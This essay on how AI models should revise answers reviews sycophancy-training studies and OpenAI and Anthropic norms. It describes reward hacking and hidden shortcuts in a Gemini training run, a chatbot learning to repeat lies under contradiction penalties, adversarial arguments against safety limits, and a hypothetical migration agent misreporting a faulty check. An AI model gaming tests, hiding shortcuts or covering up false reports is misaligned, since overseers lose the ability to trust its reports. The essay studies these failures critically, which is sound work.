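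Balanced training had small drawbacks. In a separate test, another model argued for false claims over several rounds. The tested model adopted those claims 61% of the time before training, 23% after balanced training and 15% after training only to resist. A small Mistral model also accepted slightly fewer right corrections after balanced training (59%, down from 66%), though it kept twice as many of its right answers.

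Balanced training also made the 70B model a better partner in debates. Before training, debating a weaker model could considerably lower its accuracy if it answered first. After training, it nearly always raised the weaker model's accuracy towards its own, whichever answered first.

The balanced model seems to have learned to compare how plausible the two answers are. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of the smaller Llama model's decisions to switch or stay from just the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the alternative. The other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. This rule is sensible for trivia, where a model often rates a right answer as plausible even if it failed to produce it. It works less well when the truth is surprising. If a user correctly says that a familiar bridge closed this morning, the model may rate the claim as implausible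 and need to rely on the user's evidence.

It isn't clear why this training worked better than Ma and colleagues' joint training. The balance of examples may have mattered. Ma and colleagues' joint set for Llama-3.1 had 336 examples of resisting pressure and 875 of accepting evidence, while Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used equal numbers. The tests also differed. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built their main test from the same kind of trivia debates as their training data, which probably favoured their method, although the benefit extended to at least one different kind of challenge, "Are you sure?"

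### The case for consistency training

Some inconsistencies are worth removing. For example, a model may answer a plain question correctly but get it wrong when the user mentions a favourite option, though the user's preference shouldn't affect the answer. Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used the model's answer to the plain question as the training target.

They compared two methods. In the first, the model answers the plain question, and the researchers train it to give the same answer when the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. The second trains the model's internal activity on the two prompts to match:

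loss = average of (activity with the cue − original activity without it)²

They take this average over the model's layers and over the words that end both prompts. Both methods reduced sycophancy. On questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 27B avoided it 68% of the time before training and about 80% after either method. Its accuracy on ordinary questions rose by one or two points. Gemini 2.5 Flash already avoided 86% of the wrong suggestions, and the first method raised this to 89%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about one point.

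Using the model's own answers keeps the training up to date. When the researchers instead trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model, Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 66%. The method also doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it can teach a model to repeat its own mistakes. Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe. For the jailbreak training, they kept only the examples in which the model had refused the plain request.

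This training uses different versions of the same prompt, not successive turns of a conversation. Developers could extend it to conversations by training a model to give the same answer before and after a bare objection. But even a bare objection can be relevant, since users may object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. If the message contains a document or a good argument, the training should leave the model free to change its answer. Developers would therefore have to decide which messages should affect the answer. Irpan and colleagues similarly warn that their models might learn to ignore too much.

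### How training could produce more consistent liars

Training against contradictions could also make lies harder to detect. In *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey of AI systems that mislead people, Park, Goldstein and colleagues think that rigorous consistency checks could make it harder for AI systems to deceive credibly. But they warn that training a system against these checks might make it "a more competent and consistent liar".

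The warning is a single sentence with no experiment to support it, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A repeated lie passes any check that only compares two answers, so if something else in training rewards the lie, the model may learn to repeat it.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to sell used cars. Saying that a car has never been in an accident earns a reward *b* if it leads to a sale, and the developer adds a penalty *c* for contradictions. When a customer asks again about accidents, the possible rewards are:

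| What the chatbot does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tells the truth both times | 0 |
| Lies, then admits the accident and loses the sale | −c |
| Lies both times and makes the sale | b |

Increasing *c* lowers the reward for admitting the lie but doesn't affect the reward for repeating it. The developer could change this by checking the car's repair record. If the developer also deducts *d* whenever the record disproves the chatbot's claim, lying twice earns *b* − *d*, and honesty becomes the best policy once *d* is larger than *b*.

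The argument is weaker when a check covers many related facts. To maintain a lie about the accident, the chatbot might also have to lie about the repairs, the insurance claim and the new door, while a truthful account is consistent without extra effort. Broad checks could therefore make honesty easier to learn than deception. They help much less with isolated claims, such as whether the model ran a calculation that nobody else saw.

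### Hidden shortcuts in a Gemini training run

Google has seen something similar with a different penalty. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts it mentioned in its written reasoning. These shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes.

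Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's safety report about a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. So the penalty may have slightly reduced the shortcuts the model admitted to, but the hidden ones increased by much more.

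In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A penalty for contradictions could also remove a visible sign of bad behaviour without stopping the behaviour. But a contradiction is harder to hide than a shortcut. The model can leave a shortcut out of its reasoning and still submit the same solution, whereas to avoid a contradiction it has to change what it tells the user, and the easiest change may sometimes be to tell the truth from the start. We therefore can't use the Gemini figures to estimate how many lies a penalty for contradictions would hide.

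Penalising contradictions may be worse in another respect. A plan to cheat the grader is fairly direct evidence of a problem, but a contradiction is often a correction. A penalty for contradictions could therefore hide some lies and also discourage honest revisions, a harm with no clear counterpart in the Gemini run.

The strength of the penalty probably matters too. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that adding a monitor of written reasoning to the training reward can produce more capable and better aligned agents when they aren't optimised too heavily against the monitor. A light penalty for contradictions might also do some good. To find out, developers would need to keep some checks, such as comparisons with tool logs, out of training and use them to see whether false claims fall along with contradictions.

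## How a model should revise an answer

Before developers train a model to yield less or accept more, they have to decide which changes of answer they want. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents in which they partly decide this.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The current version dates from October 29, 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

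In an earlier version of the Model Spec, dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned against sycophancy. It wrote that the model "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user", and that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the current version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In the current version, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Users can still ask for a particular point of view, but according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model shouldn't adopt one on a guess that they would like to hear it.

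KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new version of the Model Spec also has a section on human oversight, under which models should stay correctable and make errors and risks visible. As a rule of thumb in the October 2025 version, the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does.

OpenAI separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that such defaults shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes".

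In one example in the October 2025 version, a user asks whether it is all right to enjoy reading erotica with his wife, is told that it is, and asks why the model won't help write some. OpenAI marks as a violation a reply that tells him "you've made a really good case" and starts writing the story, because it lets the user sway how the model interprets the policy. The user has barely argued, though, and most of the argument is in the model's reply.

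Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how Claude should act and why, asks Claude to avoid flattery, to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to own its mistakes without excessive self-criticism. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour because fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test. Claude should hold to these constraints even when an argument for crossing one seems compelling, though it may grant that the argument is interesting.

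Both documents describe aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests for measuring how well models follow it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Norms for changing an answer have the same weakness unless someone tests them on cases where they go wrong.

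### When to change an answer

The most natural norm is that a model should change an answer only for a reason it can state. The mere fact that a user objected is rarely much of a reason, so requiring the model to give one should prevent some capitulation.

But good judgements don't always come with reasons. Given a blurry photo of a small brown bird, a model may call it a willow warbler, look again and call it a chiffchaff, without being able to name the feature that changed its answer. Birdwatchers do this too. A strict rule requiring a reason for every revision would either make the model keep the worse answer or push it to invent a reason, and models are already unreliable at explaining their own earlier turns.

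The norm holds if "on a second look it seems more like a chiffchaff, though I can't say why" counts as a reason. This reason is weak, but the user can see that. The norm still forbids a model from giving in to pressure and presenting the change as a discovery.

A model should also recheck its answer before it concedes, because once it has written "You're right, I apologise", those words are in the context and the rest of the reply has to fit them.

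When the user is the best source, such as on the spelling of her own surname, the model should accept her correction without rechecking. In other cases, a recheck can reproduce the original mistake, since models that reason at length often make the same error every time. The model should therefore check by a different method where it can, such as using a calculator, running a search or consulting the original document.

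The size of a change in a model's confidence should match the strength of the reason for it, roughly as Bayesian theories of belief require, but even a small change can be enough to switch the model's advice completely. Suppose a guest with a nut allergy asks about a cake, and the model, going by the recipe, puts the chance of nuts at 1%. The guest then vaguely remembers that the baker sometimes uses almond flour, a weak reason that might raise the chance to 5%. If a reaction would be 50 times as bad as missing the cake, the guest should avoid the cake whenever the chance of nuts is above about 2%, so the model should change its advice from "go ahead" to "ask the baker first".

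This doesn't refute the norm, which applies to the model's confidence. Advice also depends on what a mistake would cost, and so does the decision to hedge. OpenAI's October 2025 version ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. That ranking doesn't settle when a model should hedge. Give the outcomes evenly spaced scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and let *p* be the probability that the answer is right. The expected scores are:

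confident answer = 4p

hedged answer = 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

no answer = 2

A confident answer is best when *p* is above 50%, and giving no answer is best below that, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident mistake scores much worse, at −4, hedging becomes best when *p* is between 50% and about 83%. So if an objection lowers a model's confidence from 90% to 70%, the model should soften its answer about a drug interaction, but might reasonably leave its answer about a film's release date alone.

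### After the answer has changed

A model that changes its answer should say so and explain why. Otherwise the user may not notice, or may notice and not know which answer to trust.

In a long coding session, though, a model may revise dozens of small things, and announcing each one would make the few that matter hard to notice. Explaining revisions can also weaken security, because a model that says exactly which sentence persuaded it to lift a refusal shows a manipulator what works.

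OpenAI's rule of thumb for uncertainty helps with the coding session. Applied there, it means the model should announce a change that would, or should, affect what the user does. The model should mention changing the tax rate in a spreadsheet the user has already sent to a client, but it need not mention renaming a variable in a draft nobody has run. As for manipulators, the model can say that its answer has changed without listing everything that contributed to the change.

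A model should also be careful when explaining why it changed its answer. If it says "I recalculated and got 408", the user can check the result, but "I misread your question earlier" may only be a guess about a past turn.

The model should then correct whatever depended on the old answer. If it gave the wrong area for a patio, the number of paving slabs, the amount of sand, the delivery weight and the price are also wrong. In an experiment by Hase and colleagues, a model learned an edited fact but almost never changed the conclusions that should have followed, which suggests that models won't make these corrections automatically.

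No model can follow up every consequence of a revision, and some corrections do damage. An agent that finds a mistake in Monday's version of a file might restore Sunday's version and erase everything a colleague added on Tuesday. A more workable approach is to correct what the user is likely to rely on, mention anything else that may be affected, and ask before making a correction that is hard to undo.

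### Facts, values and safety limits

Under all these norms, reasons can change an answer. That works for facts, since a user's wish that a bridge were open is not evidence that it is open.

For matters of taste, the user's wishes are most of the evidence. If a user says the model's retirement party speech is too solemn, the model doesn't need proof before making it lighter. Moral questions are somewhere in between. A good argument about euthanasia can be a reason to change a view, but the user's annoyance isn't. OpenAI's October 2025 version largely avoids the problem by having the model set out the main positions on such questions without taking a stance, except on fundamental violations of human rights.

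Safety limits work differently again, because developers set them partly to hold when a user argues against them. But a question can fall into more than one category. "How much of this weedkiller would harm a child?" is a factual question that may also touch a safety limit, and the person asking could be a parent whose toddler has just got into the shed.

Where a limit lies is a separate question from whether a case falls under it. The parent can't talk the model out of its rule against helping to poison someone, but can show that the rule doesn't apply. A poisoner can tell the same story, so the model needs to consider what its reply would make possible if the story were false. Telling the parent to call a poison control centre immediately, and to have the bottle ready, helps a child who needs it and is of almost no use to a poisoner. The model should refuse to give the dose that would go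 unnoticed in orange juice, whatever story comes with the request.

### Arguments a model can't rebut

A model that refuses to change its answer when it can't find anything wrong with an opposing argument is sometimes just being stubborn, but not always.

People regularly keep a belief after hearing an argument against it that they cannot refute, and they are often right to do so. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that a runner can never finish a race, because there is always half of the remaining distance still to cover. Few of his listeners could have found the error, but they were right to go on believing that runners finish races, because they had better evidence for that than for Zeno's premises.

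Long arguments are also weaker than they feel. If a conclusion depends on five independent premises, each 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A model can find every step plausible and still have little reason to accept the conclusion, especially if it already had strong evidence against that conclusion.

Who chose the argument also matters, because someone trying to get a dangerous recipe out of a model can try hundreds of arguments and keep the one it can't rebut. Suppose that in a million conversations where a user argues for crossing a catastrophic limit, ten of the arguments are sound, and the model fails to find the flaw in 1% of the rest. That leaves about 10,000 unsound arguments that it can't rebut. If the model acted whenever it couldn't find a flaw, it would be acting on a sound argument only about one time in a thousand.

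The first argument against refusal is that every dogmatist could use this defence. In 1990 the magazine columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct solution to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. Thousands of readers, many with doctorates, wrote to tell her she was wrong. Her argument was short and sound, but they rejected it because the conclusion seemed absurd. A model that treated surprising conclusions as proof of a hidden flaw in the argument would make the same mistake, and nobody could argue it out of an error it was sure about.

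The limit may also be wrong. Anthropic concedes that fixed rules can be "applied poorly in unanticipated situations", and an argument the model can't rebut may be the first sign of such a situation.

For factual questions, the objection seems partly right, in that a model may keep its answer only if its evidence is stronger than the argument against it. The model should be able to say what that evidence is. It should also admit that it can't find the flaw in the argument, because calling the argument obviously fallacious would then be a lie. Usually it should become somewhat less confident too. Saying "I can't fault your reasoning, but three separate measurements disagree with it" gives the user something to work on.

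Safety limits are different because the model has to decide what to do as well as what to believe. Someone with a gambling problem may ask a friend to keep their bank card for the night, whatever they say later. At midnight they may give an excellent argument for having it back. The friend can agree that the argument is excellent and still refuse, because the arrangement was made for this situation. A model can likewise grant that an argument for crossing a safety limit is interesting and decline to act on it.

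This policy will sometimes produce the wrong action. It is still worth having where wrongly complying would be much worse than wrongly refusing. A person with more information can usually reverse a mistaken refusal, but nobody can take back instructions for a nerve agent. The policy is much harder to justify for ordinary limits. A homework tutor that ignored every argument for showing a worked solution would mostly just teach badly. So the list of limits that no argument can change should be short.

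When an argument can't change the model's behaviour on the spot, the model still needs a way to raise it with its developers. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new section on oversight has the model flag its disagreements with decisions. If a limit is mistaken, the developers can then change it for everyone, after more thought than one conversation allows.

It is less clear whether a model will hold a limit that it no longer finds justified. Anthropic tries to prevent this problem by explaining its reasons, in the hope that Claude will agree with them. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* objects that this looks like an invitation to debate. Explanations give a user something to attack, but without them a model has nothing to guide it in unclear cases, and it may need them to tell a worried parent from a poisoner. It seems better to give the model reasons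 but have it keep the limit even if it stops accepting them, though experiments are needed to show how well this works.

### Three conversations

A user asks whether glass is a liquid, since old windows are thicker at the bottom. The model answers that it isn't, and that old panes are uneven because of how glassmakers made them. The user writes, "No, that's wrong."

A bad reply would be: "You're right, and I apologise for the confusion. Glass is actually a very slow-moving liquid." Nothing has happened to justify the change of answer, and the apology makes the error sound like a correction.

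A better reply would be: "I've thought it through again and I still don't think glass flows at room temperature. Some old panes are thickest at the top or the side, which wouldn't happen if the glass were sinking. Did you read something that says otherwise?" Here the model rechecks its answer, adds evidence the user hasn't seen, and asks for the reason the user didn't give. If the user objects again without giving a reason, the model doesn't need a third argument. It can say that they disagree and leave it there.

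In another conversation, a user describes a sore throat and a fever. The model says a virus is the most likely cause, in which case antibiotics wouldn't help. The next day the user reports a positive rapid test for strep, a bacterial infection.

This is good evidence, and it is possible to estimate how good. Say the model put the chance of strep at 25%, and the test detects 86% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of other sore throats. Then:

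P(strep | positive) = (0.25 × 0.86) / (0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.05) ≈ 85%

One bad reply would be, "As I said, most sore throats are viral, so rest and drink plenty of fluids." That advice was sensible yesterday, but the chance of strep is now 85%. Another would be, "You have strep. Take the antibiotics you have left over from last winter." This states a probable diagnosis as certain and skips everything a doctor would ask first. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec marks a similarly flat diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension", as a violation.

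A good reply might be: "That changes my answer. I thought a virus was more likely, but a positive test makes strep the probable cause. I also said antibiotics wouldn't help, and that may no longer be true. Please contact a doctor today about treatment, and mention any allergy to penicillin. If you have trouble breathing or can't swallow, get urgent help." The sentence about antibiotics is easy to leave out, but without it the user might accept the new diagnosis and still follow the old advice.

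With a negative result, the same calculation would have put the chance of strep at about 5%. The model should then have kept its answer and become more confident in it, even if the user was hoping for a prescription.

The last conversation is between a manager and an AI agent that is moving 12,000 customer records to a new database. At two o'clock the agent reports that it has copied and checked every record. At four it discovers that its check compared the new database with itself, so it could not have failed. A proper comparison shows that 340 records are missing. The agent has already scheduled the old database to be deleted that night.

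If the model copied the missing records and then wrote, "Migration complete. All 12,000 records verified," the manager wouldn't learn that the two o'clock report was false, or that last week's migration, which used the same check, might also have lost records. The message would be true by then, and a training penalty for contradictions would favour it because it doesn't contradict the earlier report.

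A good reply starts with the correction: "My two o'clock report was wrong. I said I had checked all 12,000 records, but the check was faulty, and 340 are missing from the new database. They are still in the old one, so I've cancelled tonight's deletion. If you've told anyone the move is finished, they should know that it isn't. I used the same check last week, so the records I checked then need another look too. Shall I copy the 340 now?"

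Researchers have trained models to volunteer this kind of confession, but here the agent also has to act on it. It cancels the deletion without asking because the manager could lose the only copy of 340 records while the agent waits for an answer, and a cancelled deletion is easy to reschedule.
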